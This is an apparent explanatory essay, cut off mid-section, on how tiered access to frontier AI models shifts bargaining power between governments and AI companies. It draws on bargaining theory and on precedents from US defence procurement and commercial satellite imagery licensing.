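# Tiered access to frontier AI and the balance of power between governments and AI companies

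## Access tiers and bargaining power

Tiered access to frontier AI means giving some users a stronger model than others get, or the same model earlier. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, and during 2026 they have increasingly opened their strongest systems to governments and chosen partners before the public, or instead of it. The usual reason is safety, since a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who defend computer networks and the people who attack them. But controlling access also lets the companies decide who has to wait. Governments want these models for defence, intelligence and ordinary administration, while the companies want contracts, permission to sell, and some control over how customers use their products. The two sides therefore bargain over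 the terms of access, among other things.

### One model on several sets of terms

An access tier is a class of users who get a model, a version or a release date that others do not. The privileged tier gets the strongest capability, or gets it first. Companies separate tiers by release date, strength of safeguards, hosting and type of user, and often combine these.

The simplest way to tier access is by release date. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety practices for AI developers, describes a staged release in which the developer first offers the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model running on the company's own machines. The developer watches for dangerous behaviour and publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, only if it is confident that the risk is small.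 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages as early as 2019. The order matters because a developer can still repair or withdraw a model while it runs in a few known places.

A company can sell one system as two products by applying different safeguards, so a lower tier need not contain a less capable model. OpenAI vets cyber defenders who want its more advanced capabilities and puts stricter automated safeguards on the general model, according to ORF Middle East, a research institute. *No Longer a Fable, Not a Myth Either* (News Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic similarly built Fable 5 for general sale on the same underlying architecture as its restricted Mythos 5.

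A company's control over a model after selling access depends on who hosts it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open. On a public service, the model runs on computers the company controls, so the company can monitor use and cut off a customer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tightening access as capability rises, with developers of frontier models keeping the ability to monitor and throttle use, revoke access, and patch or retire models. The company has less control over a copy on a government's classified network, because the government controls the machines and the company's staff may see little of what happens on them. Nobody can revoke access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run it.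 The controls that make a release safer also have commercial and political uses, since a company that can revoke access after misuse can also revoke it in a dispute.

Policy bears most directly on which types of user get access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on cyber defence, sorts defenders by how much depends on them and how safely they could handle a powerful tool. Developers would promote weak capabilities widely, put identity checks and fine-grained controls around stronger ones, and deny the strongest to everyone except a few vetted defenders. At the extreme, only the developer and governments would have access. In one example scheme, a government or other owner keeps a very capable system to itself and runs simulated attacks on other organisations as a service, so that they learn their weaknesses without using the system themselves. The report still treats denial as harmful,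 because attackers can steal models, build their own or use open ones just behind the frontier, leaving excluded defenders poorly equipped to face them.

### What a government can get

Governments come into these arrangements as testers, as customers and as gatekeepers, and the three roles carry different kinds of power.

A government that tests a model before release learns what the model can do and how easily users can get round its safeguards, but it does not gain a right to use the model in its own work. The legal basis for such testing varies. The European Union's AI Office has published statutory powers to demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, while the US preview under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is voluntary and depends on a classified threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the London defence institute RUSI, centres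 on this contrast. Her complaint is less about tiers themselves than about accountability: who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

As a customer, a government cares about a model's price, performance and hosting, and about usage restrictions, which are the supplier's contractual limits on what customers may do with the model. It can negotiate or leave, like any other customer.

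A government with a say over who else gets access to a model has a power that no ordinary customer has. It can block a foreign buyer or approve a favoured one even if it doesn't use the model itself, and so can affect the company's income from other customers. In practice, a government's roles overlap, and the same government may test a model and then negotiate to buy it a few months later. Hurel points out that governments can also compel what companies offer voluntarily.

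### Outside options, lock-in and hold-up

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from a deal. Much of it comes from a party's outside option, which is what that party would have if the deal fell through. For example, a house seller with a firm offer from a second buyer has a better outside option than a seller who must move out on Friday and has heard from nobody else.

Switching costs are the money, time and lost performance involved in changing supplier. Lock-in occurs when these costs are high enough to keep a buyer with a supplier it would not choose afresh, as when the owner of a cheap printer keeps buying expensive cartridges because no others fit. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, call the resulting pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. Buyers may not lose overall, because sellers who expect high profits later compete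 hard for the first sale, and in the simplest theoretical cases the early discount makes up for the later mark-up. But they think the outcome is usually worse than this, and that switching costs are more likely to raise prices on balance. Switching costs also make it hard for a newcomer to win over other firms' existing customers on a large scale, though a newcomer that targets first-time buyers may find the market easier to enter.

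Hold-up is demanding better terms after the other side has made investments that are useful only in this relationship. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant built beside a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract on quantity, quality and price, but they can't specify every impurity in advance, and ten years later ash content turns out to matter. The mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, and it can charge heavily for anything better because hauling coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a great deal. Hart attributes the mine's power to residual control rights, which let the owner of an asset decide whatever the contract left open. Contracts for AI models have the same gap. No one can list in advance every use that an army or a tax office will find for a general-purpose model, so who decides about the unlisted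 uses may matter more than the list.

The plant could protect itself by buying the mine, but the mine's manager, now an employee, would have less reason to think up improvements because the new owner could take part of the gain. Or the plant could locate at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport. Buyers follow the same reasoning when they pay to keep a second supplier of the same product in business, as a café does when it buys a fifth of its bread from a more expensive bakery across town. An anchor customer is a buyer whose orders are large enough to sustain a supplier or a market. If a school's daily lunch order is all that keeps a village bakery open, the bakery has little room to argue about the price of rolls, at least until the school finds that nobody else will deliver.

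### The price of a deal

Suppose that a model is worth v to a government and costs a company c to supply. Without a deal the government can still get something worth a_G, from a rival's model perhaps, and the company can make a_F by serving others. At a price p, the government is better off than its alternative by v − p − a_G, and the company is better off than its alternative by p − c − a_F. These two gains always add up to v − c − a_G − a_F, so the price only divides the total. If the two sides split it equally, the two gains are the same size, and solving for p gives

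p = ½(v − a_G + c + a_F)

The equal split has a long-standing basis in bargaining theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people of equal bargaining skill would agree on. He required that no other available deal leave both better off, that a symmetrical situation have a symmetrical solution, and that removing options the two would not have chosen leave the outcome unchanged. Only the deal that maximises the product of the two gains meets all these conditions, and where money can change hands freely, it gives both sides the same profit. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modelled offers and counteroffers between parties who dislike delay or fear a breakdown, and found that the outcome approaches Nash's as those pressures become very small.

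"Price" here means any concession. A company with a strong position might get money, a longer contract, or usage restrictions that the government would rather not accept. The calculation assumes that both sides can value the concession on one scale, which limits its use when a company or ministry regards a term as a matter of principle and will not trade it.

For example, if v is 100, c is 20, a_G is 50 and a_F is 10, the two sides have a total gain of 20 to share, and the price is 40. If the government then spends some years building its systems around this company's model and its alternative shrinks to 10, the price rises to 60, although the model is no better and costs no more to run. If instead the government keeps its alternative of 50 but can punish refusal, so that a company that walks away ends up at −30, the price falls to 20, which only covers the company's cost. In both cases,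 one side's alternative worsens by 40 and the price moves against that side by half as much.

The punishment result needs a fairly serious caveat. In Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), a seller who values a house at £50,000 and a buyer who values it at £70,000 settle on £60,000. A rival offer of £59,000 doesn't help the seller, because the buyer knows she would still prefer £60,000. Only an offer above £60,000 forces the buyer to match it. Muthoo applies the same reasoning to punishment, using a thief who has stolen a million dollars and a policeman open to bribes. They split the money evenly however long the prison sentence would be, because the policeman gets nothing if he reports the thief. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle that an alternative is irrelevant unless a bargainer would really take it against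 the practice of plugging alternatives into Nash's solution. The principle predicted better.

The price depends a good deal on which of the two rules applies. If neither side had an alternative, the price would be 60 and the government would keep 40. If the government has an alternative worth 50, the company must lower its price to 50 to match it, and the price stays there whether or not the government could also harm the company.

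| Situation | a_G | a_F | Price if the sides split the gain over their alternatives | Price if only an alternative worth taking counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Government locked in | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Government can punish refusal | 50 | −30 | 20 | 50 |

Lock-in hurts the government under either rule. Punishment helps it only under the equal-split rule, which fits best when talks might collapse for reasons neither side controls. In Muthoo's account, what each side receives during a deadlock can also matter, provided neither has an attractive exit. A penalty already in force during the talks can therefore weaken a company in a way that a threatened one may not. The effect of a threat depends on whether the government would carry it out after the company refused.

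### What the arithmetic leaves out

Both rules assume that the two parties bargain only once, but governments and AI companies deal with each other repeatedly. A company that gives way may therefore face the same demand next year, and a government that punishes one supplier shows the others what to expect. Muthoo finds that the side that can wait more easily generally gets more, so a ministry with an urgent need is in a weak position even if it seems to have many alternative suppliers.

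Competition among AI companies gives the government a better alternative if it can't reach a deal with one of them, an advantage that would shrink if the companies formed a common front. Hurel argues that without a shared standard for access, each company has to negotiate its terms alone, so government pressure falls on one firm at a time.

Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. But an AI company knows things about its unreleased model that a buyer cannot check, and a government may keep its criteria classified. Muthoo shows that a seller with an incentive to exaggerate cannot make an honest claim believable, and that deals that would have suited both sides fail or come late. Testing before release helps the government learn about the model, but it doesn't help the company learn the government's criteria.

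The largest omission concerns the state. Nash's 1950 paper dealt with the case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, but a government can do so through export rules and procurement law. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats play a role. Even so, a state is an unusual bargainer because it can change the rules partway through, courts may stop it, and the office that buys a model may want something quite different from the office that regulates it.

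### Entrenchment, dependence and bargaining power

One question about any tiered-access arrangement is whether it entrenches the leading companies. Solaiman saw a tension in release decisions between reducing risk and avoiding the concentration of power. Hurel suggests that early-access status with the US government can protect a company from competitors and give it an advantage in procurement. A fair test is whether a newcomer with an equally good model could get the same status, and how long that would take.

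Tiered access can also affect bargaining power by making a state dependent on a particular company. A state is more dependent the more it would lose if access stopped and the longer it would take to replace what it lost. If a country has no frontier developer of its own, a foreign government, as well as the company, may be able to cut off its access.

The answers to the other two questions need not settle which side gains bargaining power. Under the equal split, if the government is locked in and can also punish refusal, so that a_G is 10 and a_F is −30, the price stays at 40. The contract would show no change, but the two sides' combined loss from a breakdown would rise from 20 to 100.

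## American defence contracting since the 1980s

The Pentagon is the only American customer for fighter jets and attack submarines, and the US government decides which foreign countries may buy them. Despite the bargaining power this should give it, the Pentagon has often bought from companies it could not replace, without being able to check their prices. Several companies may bid to design a weapon, but once the Pentagon has chosen one, it usually depends on a single supplier for parts, repairs and upgrades during the decades the weapon stays in service.

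The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) puts competitive contracts at 50 to 60% of the money the department commits in a typical year. For aircraft, ships, vehicles and electronics, including their upkeep, the share was only 15 to 40%.

### The Last Supper

In 1993, with the Cold War over and defence budgets falling, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives over dinner at the Pentagon that there would not be enough work to keep all their companies going. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, called the evening the Last Supper. The Pentagon then let merging companies charge part of their restructuring costs to defence contracts, arguing that it would save money by buying from leaner firms. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

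The number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the government, fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. The Department of Defense counts the American suppliers in each category as follows:

| Category | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
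| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Missiles and aircraft had reached their present numbers by 1998. The counts start in 1990, so some of the fall may predate the dinner.

Government policy caused a good deal of this, though the dinner probably mattered less than the budget. Pentagon officials attribute the mergers to shrinking budgets, cheap credit and the long wait between new weapons programmes. Defence mergers averaged $10–11 billion a year during spending downturns, against $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the attacks of September 2001. The wait matters because a company that loses one competition may not be able to afford to keep its designers and skilled workers until the next. The government controls both the size of the budget and the number of new programmes. Cuts on that scale would have shrunk the industry whatever Perry had said, but they did not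 have to leave only two or three firms in each category. The government could have set a limit earlier by going to court, as it did in 1998 to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

The same officials say studies have not found a strong link between the mergers and higher programme prices, and they worry more about weaker innovation and fragile supply. The lack of a strong link to prices is not very surprising, because the Air Force ends up with one maker of the finished fighter whether it chooses from eight bidders or three, and its bargaining position weakens mostly after that choice.

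### Spare parts with a single maker

When engineers design an aircraft, they choose a particular valve or cable, and the company that makes it can sell replacements until the aircraft is retired. TransDigm, a Cleveland company founded in 1993, built its business on such parts. By 2017 it had bought 60 companies, and it estimated that 80% of its sales came from products that only it supplied.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) compared TransDigm's costs with the prices of 47 parts that the military had bought on 113 contracts between January 2015 and January 2017. The auditors treated a profit of up to 15% over cost as reasonable. TransDigm earned more than that on 46 of the 47 parts, with profits on individual contracts from 17% to 4,451%. The military paid $26.2 million for those parts, of which the auditors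 counted $16.1 million as excess.

The officials who bought the parts had followed the rules, and the rules explain much of the result. A contracting officer, who signs for the government, must determine that a price is fair, and the best evidence is what the part costs to make. At the time, sellers had to certify their costs only on contracts above $750,000, and even then a seller could be exempt if it faced competition or the part counted as a commercial product. Of the 47 contracts that the auditors read closely, one for each part, 32 were below $150,000. On contracts that small, an officer could ask for uncertified cost figures, but the company could refuse. Officers asked for cost data on 16 contracts, and TransDigm refused on 15. It complied on the one contract where the law required it to, which was also the only one with a reasonable profit, 11%.

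Contracting officers who lacked cost data judged whether a price was fair by looking at past prices. This worked badly because once one officer had accepted a high price, the next could cite it as evidence that the price was fair. The price of one part rose by 491% between 2007 and 2017, while inflation was about 16%. An officer who negotiated the price of that part in 2015 recorded a saving of $53,125, but the auditors later calculated that TransDigm had made $141,749 in excess profit on the order.

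Competition didn't necessarily help either. In one case, four other companies bid for a contract, which satisfied the legal test, but all four planned to buy the part from TransDigm. For eight parts, officers ran out of methods and accepted the best price they could get. At least five of them said the military needed the part too urgently to wait.

The auditors did not choose a random sample, so their results do not show what TransDigm earned across all its defence sales. They borrowed the 15% benchmark from rules for other types of contract, but checked it against eight comparable contracts with certified costs, on which profits averaged 13.9%. In *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019), lawyers writing for Inside Government Contracts stressed that the company had complied with the pricing law.

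TransDigm nevertheless repaid the $16.1 million, as Inside Defense reported. Lawmakers asked for a wider audit, and according to Bloomberg Law's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits* (2021), the inspector general judged 150 of 152 later contracts to be unfairly priced. TransDigm replied that auditors should measure profit against revenue, that they had left out real costs, and that the Pentagon had paid less than commercial customers did for similar parts. Measuring profit against revenue changes the percentages but not the profit in dollars. A profit of 4,451% of cost is about 98% of the selling price, and 15% of cost is about 13%. If the auditors did leave out real costs, the profit in dollars would be lower.

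Part of the explanation is that the sums are tiny beside a defence budget of hundreds of billions, so nobody senior bargains over a $100,000 order. The officer who does has an aircraft waiting for the part, so the government has almost no alternative to a deal. Congress and the inspector general could embarrass the company afterwards, which probably helped to get the money back, but this didn't help the officer during the negotiation.

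### Repairs that only the maker can do

The Pentagon can also become dependent on a company by failing to buy technical data, the drawings, manuals and process instructions that let someone other than the maker repair or copy a part. Data rights determine what the government may do with this information, including whether it may show it to a rival company. Broadly, the government gets unlimited rights to data on technology that it alone paid to develop, and much narrower rights when a company developed the technology with its own money. The law also gives the government unlimited rights to data for operating and maintaining equipment, but excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", which many serious repairs require.

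*Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traces the consequences through five weapons. A programme office has to decide early on which data to buy, when it can hardly know what repairs the weapon will need in twenty years. If it asks for everything, the price goes up or companies decline to bid. If it asks for too little, nobody may notice until production is ending and the military wants to do its own repairs or hold a competition for them. By then, only the original maker can do the work, and it sets the price of the missing data. In a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, half reported gaps of this kind, and nearly half said companies' prices for data or rights were not fair and reasonable.

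If a company paid to develop even a few components of a system that the government otherwise funded, the government can't give a rival the complete plans. Pentagon officials call this "Swiss cheese" data rights.

All five programmes in GAO's study were in this position, though GAO had picked them because they had known data problems. For over a decade the Navy has failed to buy the rights to certain radio-frequency cables for its F/A-18 fighters, so mechanics take them from grounded aircraft. The Army never got full rights to its basic Stryker armoured vehicle, and in 2024 it gave the maker a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition.

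The largest case is the F-35, a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin with engines from Pratt & Whitney. Military mechanics cannot repair some of its serious corrosion without the contractor's help, because they lack the data. The programme office often receives out-of-date copies of data, so it pays for access to the contractor's computer systems to see current information. GAO told the Pentagon in 2014 to draw up a plan for the F-35's intellectual property, and the programme released one in July 2025.

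The share of time in which American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The programme office wants $13.7 billion more than planned through 2031 to raise the figure to 80%, but GAO warns that this plan doesn't solve the old problem of access to technical data. Missing data can explain only part of the decline. The military also bought too few spare parts and funded new jets before repair facilities, and some suppliers can't make more parts. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Pentagon was sending 73% of F-35 parts back to industry for repair because military depots lacked capacity, although the depots could fix them more than twice as fast. The military services must take over management of the aircraft's upkeep by October 2027 (GAO, 2023), and they will still need the technical data to do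 it.

Programmes can obtain some of the technical data and rights they lack by asking while companies still want an order from them. When the Army ordered a new gun system for the Stryker, it gave higher marks to bidders offering more data rights, and got a complete set of plans for that part of the vehicle. The Navy obtained a full data package for the F/A-18 as part of its last order of aircraft, in return for giving the maker first refusal on some of the later work.

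### The Great Engine War

The Air Force once ended its dependence on a sole supplier by paying for a second one. In 1970 it chose Pratt & Whitney over General Electric (GE) to develop the F100 engine for the F-15 fighter, and it later used the F100 in the F-16 too. The engine could stall so badly in flight that pilots had to shut it down and restart it, and its parts wore out quickly. Pratt said that the engine met the specification and that it would fix the problems if the Air Force paid. Drewes (1987), an Air Force colonel, concedes in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* that the contract had not specified durability or ease of maintenance. The contract in Hart's example of the power plant and the coal mine has a similar gap, because it does not specify the coal's ash content.

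At first, Air Force officials used GE mainly as a threat. Air Force colonel James Rodriguez writes in the Defense Acquisition University's *Defense Acquisition Research Journal* (2025) that Congress provided $82.5 million for an alternative engine from GE, and the Air Force added $33 million from a Navy engine project. GE built the engine, later called the F110, from parts of two existing designs.

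In December 1982, before the formal competition opened, Pratt offered to supply almost 2,300 engines at fixed prices with new warranties, and said this would save about $3 billion. Drewes notes that Pratt was offering terms it had refused in 1977 and 1978. The Air Force rejected the offer, partly because some of the warranties depended on the government paying to finish improvements to the engine. It invited both companies to bid for about 2,000 engines, and asked each to quote prices for all, three-quarters, half and a quarter of the order.

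The Air Force also asked for much stronger terms than it had before. The maker would have to fix any defect for three years or 1,000 flight hours. The hottest and most fragile parts had to last eight years or 3,000 cycles of hard use, and the company had to guarantee a limit on how often mechanics would need to take the engine out of the aircraft. The Air Force wanted data good enough to buy spare parts elsewhere, with either unlimited rights to it or a price for any rights the company held back. It had reason to want other suppliers, since Pratt had quoted $2,469 each for one nozzle assembly that a small New York firm offered at $1,395.

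Pratt offered a warranty for about 9% of the engines' expected field costs to the Air Force if it won every engine, but for about three times those costs if it won even one fewer. GE's warranty was cheaper if it won a smaller share. In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt, and kept the right to change the split every year. GE's share fell from 75% in the 1985 budget year to 54% in 1986 and 36% by 1990, as Pratt improved its terms. Over the six years GE sold 795 engines and Pratt 769.

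The engines clearly improved. When Drewes wrote, the Air Force had not been able to make the GE engine stall in the old way under any conditions, and it forecast that cost per flight hour, maintenance hours and engine removals would fall by 30 to 50%. In *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, Camm and Glennan (1993) judged both companies' revised engines to be exceptional successes that lasted longer and cost less to support. They attributed some of this success to each company changing selected parts of an existing engine instead of starting again. Pratt had also begun work on some of its improvements before the competition, so rivalry probably doesn't account for all of the gain.

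The savings are harder to establish. The Air Force estimated them at $3 billion over 20 years, and Rodriguez considers it difficult to tell whether they materialised. Competition also added the cost of developing the GE engine, a higher price for splitting the first order, and the expense of two sets of spare parts and training. Pratt had claimed that its own offer as sole supplier would also save $3 billion. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, but if Pratt's was even roughly right, much of the benefit may have come from the threat of competition, before the Air Force ordered any GE engines for its fighters. GAO accepted the split in 1984 as reasonable despite the extra cost, citing a more responsive supplier and protection against interruptions in production. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009) similarly says that the Air Force mainly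 wanted reliable engines and got them.

### The F-35's cancelled second engine

Congress tried to repeat the experiment with the F-35. In the mid-1990s it told the Pentagon to develop GE's F136 engine as an alternative to Pratt's F135. The Pentagon tried to end the project in its budget for 2007, but Congress kept restoring the money until 2011, when it gave in.

The argument over a second engine for the F-35 was about how far competition would have to lower prices to recover the cost of the extra engine. Pentagon cost analysts estimated 25%, the Institute for Defense Analyses 40% and GAO about 12%. The first two groups thought a second engine was unlikely to save money unless the Pentagon also held competitions for long-term support, where sole suppliers have the most power. Opponents added that two engines would mean smaller production runs and two supply chains. Supporters answered that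 by 2035 the F-35 might make up 95% of American crewed fighters, so a serious fault in its only engine could ground most of the fighter force.

By 2009 the Pentagon had paid Pratt $7.3 billion for its engine and the GE team $2.4 billion for the alternative. An Air Force general estimated that year that completing the GE team's engine would bring its total cost to about $4.3 billion.

New electronics on the F-35 need more cooling air than Pratt's engine was built to supply, which wears the engine out faster. GAO has estimated that this adds $38 billion to the aircraft's lifetime cost. Rodriguez points out that the Pentagon's cost analysts had warned that Pratt's engine was already close to its temperature limits and would need more changes than GE's in order to grow. Nobody can say what GE's engine would have saved, since it would have faced the same cooling demands and had problems of its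 own.

Rodriguez concludes that the Pentagon can keep two engine makers in business by paying both to develop new technology, without fielding two engines. In 2016 the Air Force gave GE and Pratt $1.01 billion each to build prototypes of a more adaptable engine. This preserved two design teams, but the Air Force decided against putting the new engine in the F-35 because it would have cost $6.7 billion and would not have fitted every version of the aircraft.

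### What carries over to AI models

When a government buys a frontier model, it is buying a commercial product developed largely with private money. The Department of Defense reports that commercial items have made up over 88% of its new contract awards since 2011. Such purchases are quicker and usually competitive, but the seller doesn't have to certify its costs and normally keeps its designs to itself. Officials say this puts the government at greater risk of lock-in. Public prices offer some protection because they let the Pentagon see what other customers pay for a model. The Pentagon loses that protection if the company sells the model only to governments and a few partners in a privileged tier.

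The advice on data rights applies fairly directly to AI, though the useful data are different. An AI company is unlikely to hand over a model's weights as part of an ordinary contract, but an agency can insist on keeping its own usage records, its test questions and results, and the instructions and software it has written around the model. Without them, it would have to start again with a new supplier. Pentagon officials recommend treating a company's private component as a sealed box with a published description of how it connects to everything else, so that another company's component can replace it. This suits a model that software reaches through a standard interface. As with the Stryker's gun, the agency should ask for these terms while several companies still want the contract.

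Changing models should be much easier than changing a jet engine, but an agency would still have to test its applications again, retrain staff and, on a classified network, get security approval for the new system. It will also have more chances to change, because companies replace their models far more often than an air force replaces its fighters. But a company can cut off a model it hosts on the same day a dispute starts, whereas an aircraft keeps flying for a while after a dispute with its maker.

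A second supplier costs the government less in AI than in fighter engines or rocket launch. The Air Force had to help pay for GE's engine, and the government has had to pay to keep a rival to a dominant launch supplier. Private customers and investors already support several frontier AI developers, and the Pentagon has contracts with more than one of them. The government's remaining expense is keeping another model approved and in regular use. Pratt made its first concessions under the threat of competition, but that threat was credible because GE had an engine that worked.

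The comparison is weakest on revenue. AI companies earn most of their money outside government, so losing a defence contract hurts them less than it hurts a maker of submarines. The engine makers also sold to airlines, and Pratt's attitude to the Air Force seems to have varied with its commercial prospects. Drewes links Pratt's 1982 offer partly to disappointing commercial sales. A few months later, a senior Pratt executive told a newspaper that if the company's new airliner engines succeeded, it would not matter whether the F100 survived. TransDigm, which made about a third of its sales in defence, refused 15 of 16 requests for cost data. A government therefore cannot expect to reorganise the AI industry by cutting orders, as the Pentagon reorganised its suppliers in the 1990s. To put heavy pressure on an AI company, it will have to threaten the company's sales to other customers as well.

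## Commercial satellite imagery

The US government has influenced who can buy images from American satellite companies since the industry began. These companies photograph the ground from orbit and sell the images to armies, farmers, insurers and newspapers. Images that help farmers find dry fields can also help missile crews find parked aircraft. The government therefore licenses the satellites, has limited image resolution, and has kept images from some customers during several wars. It is also the industry's largest customer. Satellite imagery is the closest precedent for tiered AI access, because private companies sold a technology with civil and military uses while the state influenced who got the best version.

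### Licences and shutter control

Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, a private company needs a licence from the Secretary of Commerce to operate an imaging satellite. The Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues these licences. No private company had such a satellite when Congress passed the law.

According to *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, a White House fact sheet on a presidential directive of March 1994, the government's spy satellites were among its most valuable intelligence assets, but other countries were starting to build satellites or trying to buy the pictures. The directive let American companies sell sharp satellite pictures abroad on condition that the government could order them to stop taking or distributing pictures that might harm national security or foreign policy. This power became known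 as shutter control, though officials now call such an order a limited-operations directive.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the Secretary of Defense decides what limits on satellite imaging national security requires, and the Secretary of State decides what limits foreign policy requires. Neither may delegate the decision. An order imposing limits should cover the smallest area and shortest time that will serve its purpose, and officials must also consider milder measures, such as delaying pictures or lowering their quality. If the Secretary of Commerce objects, the order takes effect anyway while the dispute goes to the White House.

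News organisations argued that shutter control was prior restraint, meaning government censorship before publication, which the Supreme Court has almost always found unconstitutional. An association of broadcast news directors promised to sue the first time the government used shutter control, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* predicted a court challenge.

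### Limits on sharpness

For years, American companies could not sell ordinary customers satellite images with a resolution sharper than half a metre, meaning that each pixel covers half a metre of ground. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could capture images at 0.41 metres. The US government received them at full resolution, and the company coarsened them to half a metre for everyone else. An AI company can similarly sell one model with different safeguards for different customers.

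The Commerce Department relaxed the resolution limit in June 2014 at the request of DigitalGlobe, which was by then the only large American supplier of high-resolution images and faced growing foreign competition. DigitalGlobe could sell images at 0.4 metres immediately, and at 0.25 metres six months after its next satellite began operating. A car covers about 32 pixels at 0.5 metres and about 130 at 0.25 metres, which makes it much easier to tell one type of vehicle from another.

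A separate restriction in a 1996 law still bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel sharper than those already available commercially. NOAA set the limit at a resolution of 2 metres until 2020 and then changed it to 0.4 metres.

### Buying up the pictures of Afghanistan

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all images of the area from Ikonos, a satellite with 1-metre resolution, rather than trying to use shutter control. Signal, a military communications magazine, reported that the satellite's owner, a struggling company called Space Imaging, promised that it "will not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images. UPI (2001) called this "checkbook shutter control".

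The exclusive rights cost $1.9 million a month. The agency also paid $20 per square kilometre of imagery, in orders of at least 10,000 square kilometres. With one minimum order a month, the total was $2.1 million, consistent with the estimate of at least $2 million a month in The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky*. The agency renewed the contract monthly. In November its spokesman told UPI that the public would not see the pictures before 5 January 2002.

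Buying the pictures cost the Pentagon little by the standards of a war and avoided the threatened lawsuit. It also used the pictures to assess bomb damage, although FlightGlobal reported that the Pentagon's own spy satellites could see detail approaching 10 centimetres. The sale was better for Space Imaging than a shutter control order, which would have stopped it selling to newspapers and paid it nothing. If the government did not want to defend such an order in court, the company had little reason to fear one, and so little reason to accept a low price.

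Exclusive purchase worked because Ikonos was the only satellite whose 1-metre pictures were for sale at the time. The best-known European alternative was Spot Image, a French company, and the French government forbade it to sell its 10-metre pictures of Afghanistan to anyone else.

### Licence tiers that depend on foreign competitors

The number of American remote sensing licences rose from 25 in 2006 to 73 in 2020. There were about 29 foreign systems in 2006, and by 2020 foreign operators had launched or planned over 250 more. By then, more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites. NOAA concluded in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) that many of its restrictions no longer protected national security and might have encouraged some companies to set up abroad.

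NOAA gave the example of radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud. American companies could not take radar images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. Relaxing the American limit to 0.24 metres would have let American companies match those images, but a foreign company could still have sold better ones. If NOAA relaxed each limit only after a competitor had passed it, American companies could never lead.

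A draft rule of 2019 would have sorted satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups. Companies objected that nearly all commercial satellites would count as high-risk. The final rule instead sorts them by whether customers can already get comparable pictures elsewhere:

| Licence tier | Who else offers comparable pictures | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | At least one source outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | Basic conditions only, with no shutter control |
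| Tier 2 | Only other companies with US licences | Shutter control |
| Tier 3 | Nobody | Shutter control, and possibly temporary limits written for that satellite |

Images count as comparable if buyers would accept one in place of the other, considering sharpness, colour range, how often the satellite passes over and any restrictions that foreign governments impose. The temporary limits on a completely new capability last a year, and NOAA can extend them twice. After three years, they can continue only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally requests it. The limits are meant to give the armed forces time to learn to protect themselves from a technology that foreign companies will probably have soon.

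When a foreign competitor matches an American satellite's capabilities, NOAA can move the satellite to a less restrictive tier. It cannot move the satellite to a more restrictive tier unless the company asks to change its system, and the government can no longer add conditions to a licence after issuing it, according to the Commerce Department.

These tiers work almost in reverse to the access tiers of AI companies. An AI company keeps its strongest model for selected users because it considers the model dangerous. NOAA does not restrict a picture, even one that may be dangerous, if a customer can buy the same thing abroad, because the restriction would hurt the American seller without stopping an enemy. This argument is sound as long as the foreign seller is free to sell, but allied governments can stop their own companies from selling, as France did in 2001.

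### The government as anchor customer

Licensing determined what companies could sell, but government purchases had more influence on which companies survived. In the industry's early years, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought commercial images irregularly, partly because it lacked money. The White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) replaced the 1994 directive and covered both licensing and the government's use of commercial images.

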